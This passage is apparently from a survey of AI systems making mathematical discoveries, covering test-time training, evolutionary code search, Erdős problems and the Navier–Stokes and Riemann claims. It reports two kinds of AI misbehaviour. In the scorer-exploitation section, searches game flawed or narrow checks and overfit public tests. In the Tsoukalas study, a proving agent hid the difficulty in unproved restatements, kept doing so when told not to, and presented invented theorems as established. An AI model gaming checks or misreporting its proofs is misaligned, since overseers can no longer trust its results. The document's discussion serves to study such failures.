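In the systems described so far, the model's weights never change, so the model can learn from earlier attempts only through the programs and notes in its prompt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps training the model while it works on the problem. A run has 50 steps and costs about $500. At each step, the open model gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts, and their scores determine how its weights change.

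Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score. The average hardly matters for a discovery, since one record-breaking solution is enough even if every other attempt fails. The method, TTT-Discover, therefore maximises

J = log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts and β is a positive number. Each attempt then counts in proportion to exp(βR). If β is 20, an attempt that scores 1.1 counts about seven times as much as one that scores 1.0. A larger β lets the best attempts dominate more, but the team found that a very large value early on made training unstable, so the program adjusts β as it goes.

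| Problem | Best human result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |
| Graphics-chip program on an A100, microseconds | 4,531 | 2,198 |
| The same program on an H100, microseconds | 1,371 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

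The overlap problem shows how quickly these records are beaten. The problem is to find how evenly the differences between two equal-sized groups of whole numbers can be spread out. AlphaEvolve lowered the best human figure by 0.000003, and TTT-Discover then lowered it by a further 0.000048.

The team said it reported every problem it attempted and set a new record on "almost all" of them, though *How much has discovery accelerated?* credits it with advances on every one. Experts or contest organisers reviewed the solutions.

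Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as any solution that scores above the best known one. The contest result counts by that definition, although it beat the best human by about 0.01%. The program for the A100 chip is more impressive because it runs twice as fast as the best human version. The team also gave OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, the same 25,600 attempts. The comparison was not quite fair because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of space before the model had finished.

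Work from October 2026 examines how much of this training is necessary. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the model's weights fixed and have the system write down lessons from earlier attempts to use in later ones. In their tests, which included a small model called Qwen3-8B, they found this an effective and cheaper alternative to training. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model trains on the problem and proposes a plan, and a stronger model with fixed weights turns the plan into code. If these results hold up, much of what a model gains from working on a problem is strategy that it can put into words.

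With such cheap methods available, one would expect algorithms to improve faster everywhere, but seven long-running series of public records show no clear acceleration.

### When a candidate exploits the scorer

This kind of loop improves whatever the scorer measures, which may differ from what the person wanted. Georgiev and colleagues call the result a "cheating phenomenon". In some of their problems, a function had to be positive everywhere. A computer can't test infinitely many points, so a scorer may check only a finite grid. A function that is positive at every grid point but negative somewhere in between would then pass. Because it doesn't have to meet the real requirement, it can score better than any valid solution and appear to set a record when it hasn't.

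The search can exploit a flaw in the scorer without the model intending it. If one proposal among thousands happens to benefit from the flaw, it gets a high score, the loop selects it as a parent, and later proposals build on it. A longer search is therefore more likely to find a flaw, and a surprisingly large improvement is a reason to inspect the scorer. Georgiev and colleagues saw the same problem when they used cheap language models as part of the scoring.

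Even an accurate scorer can mislead if it covers too few cases. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four such systems on 16 tasks. For the programming-contest tasks, they took the programs that did best on the public tests and rescored them on private ones. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, adapting to the public tests in ways that did not carry over. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points, whereas OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606.

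The usual remedy is a second check outside the search loop. Novikov and colleagues tested their scheduling formula on recent workloads that were not used in the search. For the attention calculation, the loop compared each edited program with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

### Search or ideas

A sceptic can object that all this is search and involves no ideas. These systems try thousands of variants and keep the best ones, much as a person can open a lock without any insight by trying every combination.

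Pelleriti and colleagues found some support for the objection. The most common type of edit in their runs only changed numerical settings. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same chain of programs. The team also tuned the numbers in 36 programs taken from the middle of runs, using Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method, with only 24 trials each. Tuning improved 22 of the 36. The team compared 15 tuned programs with the best score from the whole run, and 13 equalled or beat it. In one geometry problem, 100 rounds of evolution had reached a score of 0.521, and tuning a single program from that run raised the score to 0.886.

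So in many runs, the later rounds did work that a cheaper statistical method could have done. But that method needed a program to tune, and the model had written it. Edits that changed a program's structure were less common than tuning, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.5 times as high. Each run lasted only 100 rounds, far fewer than AlphaEvolve uses, so the proportions of tuning and structural edits may differ in the searches that produced the famous records.

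The search would be hopeless without good proposals, because a random change to the text of a program almost always breaks it. Earlier evolutionary methods avoided this by using hand-written rules for changing programs, but those rules were hard to design. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 improvements and, for each one, gave a model the original prompt ten more times. Nearly all the new programs ran. Typically, none of the ten matched the original program, but in the median case they recovered 76% of its score. The improvements were therefore not mostly luck, since a different program written from the same prompt usually achieved much of the same gain.

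Better models also shorten the search. Georgiev and colleagues compared two models on a problem about autocorrelation, which concerns how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but cost 15 to 30 times less per token, so it was still more economical, and a few dollars were enough to beat the published record. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheaper model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on the matrix problem with one part removed at a time. Results got worse when they used only a small model, and also when they turned off evolution by giving the models the same starting program every time. They published these results as curves without exact figures, but the curves indicate that the system needs both good proposals and selection.

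FunSearch's cap set was already fourteen months old when Wyeth made the "precisely zero" statement in February 2025. It was new and correct, it answered a question that mathematicians cared about, and a model had written the function that produced it. One can defend the statement only by denying that such a function contains an insight. That defence has some merit, because Wyeth's standard was conceptual knowledge, and a list of 512 points is not a concept. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at constructions "already within reach of current mathematics", where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas, and is probably the wrong tool where progress requires a deep new insight.

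One later result is harder to classify. In October 2025 five mathematicians, including Jordan Ellenberg and Geordie Williamson, were studying the possible orders of a deck of cards. They wanted pairs of orders for which the set of orders between them is as complicated as possible by a particular measure. Quanta Magazine reports that Wagner ran AlphaEvolve on the question overnight and got about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. The mathematicians worked through the short version and found that it described an enormous hypercube (a cube in many dimensions), which they had not asked for and AlphaEvolve had not identified. Nobody had noticed the hypercube in about 50 years of work on these sets.

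## Which open mathematical problems have they solved?

People had to recognise the hypercube in AlphaEvolve's program. A proof needs less interpretation because it either settles the stated question or fails. In October 2025, models were only finding solutions to Erdős problems in old papers. Within three months they were writing new proofs for some of these problems, and by the summer of 2026 they had settled questions that specialists had studied for decades.

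### The first Erdős problems

The best result from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia in December 2025 was its answer to problem 1051, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. The problem is whether a certain infinite sum of fractions must be irrational if the whole numbers in it grow fast enough. Feng and colleagues called the problem slightly non-trivial and of mild interest, and saw no earlier human argument that had obviously inspired the solution. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes how agents later turned the research paper that grew out of the solution into 8,513 lines of Lean.

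Problem 728 became better known because it was the first Erdős problem accepted as fully solved by an AI system on its own. Sothanaphan (2026) gives the history in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro had written in prose and Harmonic's Aristotle system had translated into Lean. Users of Bloom's website decided that it answered only one reading of a vague question. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to the reading they had settled on. The answer was yes, and Aristotle finished a formal proof on 6 January. Barreto chose the problem, passed on the interpretation and asked again, but supplied no mathematical ideas.

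The problem is about factorials, such as 4! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. Suppose that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, and that a and b are both somewhat smaller than n. How large can the gap k = a + b − n be? The proof shows that k can be close to any fixed multiple of log n.

It starts by setting n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The requirement then becomes

C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m),

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. One number divides another when every prime occurs in the second at least as often as in the first, so the proof can deal with one prime p at a time.

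For the right-hand side, Ernst Kummer proved in the 19th century that the number of times p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For example, if m is 3, then C(6, 3) is 20. In base 2, 3 is written as 11, and adding 11 to itself takes two carries, so 2 divides 20 exactly twice. For the left-hand side, a short calculation shows that p divides C(m + k, k) no more times than it divides some single number among m + 1, …, m + k.

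The central step is to look for an m whose digits cause many carries in every relevant base, while none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime. Such numbers are common. A digit that is at least half the base always causes a carry, and about half the digits of a typical number are that large. If m has 100 decimal digits, for example, k could be 230, which is roughly log m. In base 2, m has about 332 digits and causes about 166 carries, but few runs of 230 numbers contain a number that can be divided by 2 more than 12 times.

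Every m works for primes larger than 2k. If such a prime p divides one of the k numbers after m J times, the last J digits of m in base p must all be large, which forces J carries. For the smaller primes, the proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that fail. When M is large enough, these primes rule out fewer values in total than there are candidates, so at least one m works for every prime.

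A user called KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for this one. But the method was not new, since Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem in a similar way in 2015. When participants asked him about the proof, Pomerance replied that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his own argument, and he soon wrote one up. Barreto himself stressed that this solution, and those that followed within days for problems 401 and 729, stay close to earlier human arguments.

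### The nine problems in the Google DeepMind study

Barreto chose which problems to try, whereas *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., May 2026) reports a trial on all 353 Erdős problems whose statements volunteers had by then translated into Lean. The agent solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

The agent uses a Gemini model to write a Lean proof with gaps marked "sorry". The model repeatedly revises its draft in response to Lean's error reports until no gaps remain. The most elaborate version also stores partial proofs, has a cheaper model rank them, and sends individual gaps to AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind trained on olympiad-level theorems. The team retried the nine solved problems with a basic version that had neither the store nor AlphaProof. It solved them all, though it cost more on the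 hardest. This suggests that most of the ability came from the general-purpose model and Lean's error messages.

Problem 125, open since 1996, illustrates the difficulty of these problems. It concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive fraction of the whole numbers up to N, however large N becomes. The agent proved that they don't. Its proof uses nearly equal powers of 3 and 4, which leave gaps among the sums, and repeats the argument at larger and larger scales.

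Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements come from only seven problems, four of which were clearly resolved. A fifth was solved once people had settled what Erdős meant by "density". The agent answered two of the three parts of problem 12 and proved only a variant of problem 138, so both remain open.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at the most promising failed attempts. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words, and it kept doing so when told not to. In other cases it relied on theorems it had invented but described as established. Lean rejects both kinds of failure, but a hurried human reader might accept them.

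The same agent helped to answer a question from mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems. It first solved the problem for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent could not immediately solve that version, but a numerical search found a likely counterexample. After the team stated it in Lean, the agent proved that the counterexample worked.

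### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed positive δ.

The best known arrangements were square grids. A grid point has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those twelve neighbours one unit away. Distances whose squares are sums of two squares in more ways give more neighbours, but they need bigger grids, and the gain grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

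In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with an infinite family of arrangements that do better by a fixed power of n. The construction uses algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers. The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. There are richer number systems of the same kind. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Will Sawin explained that increasing the scale within such a system only leads back to Erdős's old bound. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step. Sawin wrote that it had not been obvious to any human why this would work.

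Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a paper explaining it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the model's task as a straightforward query to a chatbot. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the disproof was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself", as quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. Days later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

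Bloom had listed this problem among his ten most important Erdős problems only a month before the result, so it is hard to dismiss as an easy problem that nobody had bothered with. He made the list because some observers had concluded from the early AI solutions that all of Erdős's questions were trivial. He and Adamczewski later called the AI solutions to this and two other famous Erdős problems, numbers 146 and 183, a "watershed moment".

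### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a rule measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, one can undo the rule close to any point. The conjecture stated that one can then undo the rule everywhere, so two different inputs never produce the same output.

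On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It maps three numbers to three others using polynomials of degree 7. Its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, but it sends some different inputs to the same output. Adding further coordinates and leaving them unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but not in two dimensions.

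Such a rule is very hard to find but easy to check, since a computer algebra program can calculate the determinant and plug in the inputs. Others had verified the example by the next morning in London, according to Fortune (2026). Within a day it had also been formally checked in Isabelle, a program similar to Lean, and Terence Tao later wrote an explanation. It is less clear how much Claude contributed, since Alpöge is a research mathematician and the exchange that led to the example had not been published by September.

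Two more results by Alpöge and Claude followed in August, as Liu records. Alpöge and two colleagues announced Hadamard matrices of all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none had been known. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, so a computer can check these quickly. Claude also wrote, under Alpöge's direction, a 108-page manuscript that answers a 1947 question about the six-dimensional sphere. Boris Alexeev formalised that proof in Lean, and in November experts considered the construction plausible but were still examining it.

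### Green's Problem 44

Problem 44 on Green's list is to determine whether deleting numbers in a certain way must remove at least nine tenths of the whole numbers from 1 to N. The deletion uses 1,000 primes below N^0.9. For each prime, one chooses half of the possible remainders on division by that prime and deletes every number that leaves one of them. If each prime deleted half of the numbers still left, almost none would remain after 1,000 rounds.

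Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro showed that the answer is no, so for some choices more than a tenth of the numbers remain. As with Price's earlier solutions, the mathematical ideas very probably came from the model. *How much has discovery accelerated?* counts the problem as resolved but notes that Green had not yet done so on his list. The result so far has less public endorsement than the unit distance proof, which nine named specialists have vouched for.

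### A non-sofic group

A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, like the turns of a Rubik's cube. Many groups are infinite. A group is sofic if shuffles of finitely many objects can imitate any finite part of it as closely as you like, with the shuffles combining the way the group's operations do for nearly all the objects. Mikhail Gromov introduced this property in 1999, and the central question was whether every group is sofic.

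On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had constructed such a group. The construction was one of ten results that the company published together. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000, a figure that would not include any attempts on other problems. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it wrote a Lean proof of each result.

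Henry Yuen (2026), a computer scientist who had spent years on a related question, wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he felt the importance of these problems "in my bones", and singled out the non-sofic group as simple and easy to describe. Green's Problem 100 asks about soficity and a related property called hyperlinearity. Astra answered only the part about soficity.

Other specialists objected to how OpenAI had credited earlier work. Scientific American reports that a mathematician named Miller accused the company of in effect plagiarising his research. The disputed result improves the limit on how tightly balls can be packed in very high-dimensional spaces. It depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, which the paper presented as original. Lean can confirm that such a proof is valid but can't detect a missing citation, so the complaint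 affects how much of the proof counts as new, but not whether it is correct.

### Successes outside these four cases

OpenAI also used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which was more than 50 years old. It states that if a network stays connected after losing any single link, it has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the people who ran the model told it not to give up.

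The survey *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (August 2026) collected 717 named open problems from papers in which AI had done substantial work. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 were partly resolved, which leaves at most 521 full solutions. Most of these results are self-reported, and researchers rarely write papers about problems on which a model made no progress.

### Tests with problems chosen in advance

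First Proof, the test that mathematicians build from their own unpublished results, avoids that bias. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (intermediate results) for its first round. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten, and about five of its proofs held up after expert review. A majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's proofs. Because people had already proved the lemmas, the AI proofs were not discoveries in the strict sense.

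In the second round, seven of the ten problems received an acceptable answer. The organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited thirty expert referees. Two or three referees graded each of the 39 submissions on correctness, novelty and citations, without knowing where it came from.

FrontierMath Erdős, published in September 2026, is much harder, because all 68 problems were open and Bloom thought a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. In the fixed-budget run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), number 74 for $218 and number 126 for $247.

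Problem 74 is about colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues considered an infinite network in which any n points can be made two-colourable by removing at most f(n) links, where f grows extremely slowly. They suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra proved that if f grows slowly enough, three colours are enough.

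Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, which brought the total to five solved problems:

| Problem | What GPT-6 Astra established | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets with distinct sums can be denser than Erdős thought | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Nearly two-colourable networks need at most three colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
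| 126 | Sums of pairs from any n numbers involve many different primes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every growth rate of a certain kind occurs for some forbidden pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection of them has a different total. Powers of two work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős believed that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, however small the fraction, the largest number can be below that fraction of 2ⁿ for some n. The model first succeeded in the fixed-budget run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did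 not count that success in the score because a mistake about the model's prices had let it spend $405.

In repeated runs, GPT-6 Astra's success varied widely by problem. It solved problem 74 every time, by what appear to be three different arguments, but failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The 63 problems still unsolved in these runs included the sunflower conjecture, which concerns how many sets are needed to guarantee that some of them overlap in the same way. The model may have failed on some problems because it reached its spending limit while writing a correct argument in Lean.

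### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, far more than anyone had released at once before. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an influential statement about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

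Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems gives a yield of about 9%. Using the 722 manuscripts instead gives 18%, but that counts related papers separately. Both figures are rough, because one group may answer several problems or only part of one, and OpenAI published only what it judged significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some mathematicians also suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, in which case it may have chosen ones it could answer.

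The largest uncertainty is how many of the results are correct. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. If each group counts as one main result, that is about 156 formally checked results, or 4% of the problems tried. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement for each of these matches the original question.

Corrections began within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits the discovery to OpenAI's own audit, whereas Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) credits outside experts. According to Infobae, OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims and add missing assumptions. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up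 2.4% of the total, but more errors may remain because few people had read the rest.

The true error rate is probably higher. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking agent based on GPT-6 Astra, found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. One part of the agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real. Liu is not a neutral judge of the tool, and a mistake can be anything from a slip in a formula to a gap that invalidates the proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

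Specialists have been slow to check the manuscripts, partly because many are hard to read. Buzzard went through thirty in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before, and Michael Douglas of Harvard University called the release the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

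## How much of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came from the models?

OpenAI released its October manuscripts between the year's two most famous results. It announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations on 8 September 2026, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Both concern Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. Only one of the seven had been solved before September.

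### What OpenAI's proof establishes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any external force. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid is incompressible.

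Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity works against this by smoothing the motion. Infinite speed has no physical meaning, so a singularity would mean that the equations can "break", as Plus Magazine puts it.

The official Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one settles it. Under statements A and B, a smooth flow with no external force stays smooth forever, either in unbounded space or in a space that repeats periodically. Under C and D, some smooth starting flow, combined with some smooth external force, breaks down. OpenAI announced proofs of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

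A and C could both be true, because A assumes no external force and C allows one. OpenAI's proof therefore answers the prize question as the institute wrote it, but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one.

If the equation includes a force, a mathematician can work backwards by choosing a flow u that blows up, putting it into the equation and solving for the force f that would produce it. Usually f blows up too, which means pushing the fluid infinitely hard. The hard part is designing a flow for which the other terms in the equation become enormous but cancel precisely enough that f stays smooth.

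OpenAI describes the solution as a vortex that starts from rest, spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the energy finite. For example, if the speed doubles while the core's volume falls to an eighth, the energy in the core halves.

### The 88-hour run

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They launched agents on all the open ones and on a few other important questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

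The researchers split the agents into groups whose members could message each other. For Navier–Stokes, they suggested statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had found an Euler flow that develops a singularity with no external force.

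This persuaded the researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and switched to a further trained version of the model when it became available. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof ran about 10,000 agents at once and worked from such prompts. OpenAI says the prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If so, people decided when to share ideas, but the model produced them.

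The agents reached a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, thousands of times what Adamczewski and Bloom paid for most of their solved Erdős problems.

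OpenAI published a written proof along with the Lean code. The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) still added the condition "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". Anders Hansen's team found that the written proof differs from the code, so the case for correctness depends mainly on the code and on people's judgement that its formal statement matches statement C or D.

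### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

The rumour turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Using Claude, Codex and other tools, they had spent most of a year on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed singularities with rough external forces. Buckmaster and Alpöge wanted to do the same with smooth forces, and Buckmaster says they succeeded for the Euler equations on 15 August and verified the proof in Lean a week later.

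They made the work public on 7 September, the night before OpenAI's announcement. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that, besides the Euler result, they released proofs about fluid in a porous material and about the Boussinesq equations, with Lean code for others to check.

Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard of the pair's progress and adopted the same method for the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied it: "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." He said that OpenAI's model had solved its Euler problem by entirely different means. That problem also differed in that it involved no external force. But Howlett notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

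OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Buckmaster said that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used his data, and was not accusing anyone.

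The two sides also disagree about how to share the credit. OpenAI says it contacted the pair on 6 September, believing they too had solved Navier–Stokes, and offered a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. It then learned that they had solved the forced Euler problem, and it acknowledges that they did so first. Buckmaster says he declined the company's proposals.

Buckmaster found the similarity suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else working on the prize problem with a smooth force. But the agents could have found this approach without a leak, because the official problem permits a force, the researchers had suggested that version to some groups, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. A leak through training data is harder to exclude, because outsiders can't inspect the data. Axios calls this a question of trust, since researchers need to know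 whether they can safely use a company's tools on unpublished work.

Whichever explanation is right, the general approach came from humans. Howlett and Buckmaster both credit it to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The agents can be credited with the construction that made the approach work for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force.

### How much the rumour gave away

A rumour that somebody has solved a problem can help others solve it, even though it contains no mathematics, because it gives them reason to think the problem is within reach and worth a long search. A hint of this kind had already helped AlphaEvolve with Nikodym sets.

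The rumour OpenAI describes, that "two of them have fallen", did not identify which two of the six open Millennium problems had been solved, leaving 15 possible pairs. It also did not indicate whether the answer was a proof or a disproof. OpenAI does not report telling the agents about the rumour. If its account is complete, the rumour affected how much the company spent and when, but the agents still had to find the whole argument.

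A more specific rumour would have helped much more. The word "forced" alone would have pointed researchers to statements C and D and a small set of papers. By 6 September OpenAI believed, because of the rumour, that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, so the rumour must have named the problem by then. OpenAI says it decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because the agents had succeeded with Euler, but does not say whether the researchers already knew the name when they made that decision. A dated record of what they had heard and of every prompt they sent would settle this. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts.

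### What the Riemann hypothesis states

Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which one can write either as a sum over all whole numbers or as a product over the primes:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … = ∏ 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ).

These formulas work when the real part of s is greater than 1, and a standard method extends the function to almost every other complex number. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

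The zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. A smooth formula estimates how many primes lie below x, and a zero with real part σ contributes an error of roughly x^σ to that estimate. If every σ is 1/2, the total error stays close to the square root of x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

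The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. These describe primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians often use the name for still broader families, which Alpöge's proof does not cover.

### What Alpöge credits to Claude

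Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he had Claude working on how to combine two ideas from a toy problem, a setting where the mathematics is easier, and then guided the work to the right analogous situation for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

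The argument comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, the method builds a polynomial of degree d that has a zero at every solution, with each zero counted m times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most d/m solutions.

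Differentiating a polynomial shows whether it has repeated zeros. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, and Alpöge compares the difficulty to "differentiating whole numbers". The proof instead uses a chain of theta lifts to imitate multiplicity. A theta lift is a standard way to turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries, and each lift stands in for one extra repetition of a zero.

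Alpöge's main example of Claude's contribution is the length of this chain. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested using √X lifts, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says there were tens of such moments. Maier reads the note as crediting Claude with the idea of the chain itself. In the passage in Mowshowitz's post, however, Alpöge writes that the toy problem "led us" to examine chains, and he credits only the length specifically to Claude.

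A model from another company, OpenAI, may have supplied part of the starting point for the Riemann proof. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with OpenAI's announcement of a "Stepanov determinant". On the same day, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that every zero's real part is below 1 by at least some fixed amount. In the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford called the step from there to the full hypothesis "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

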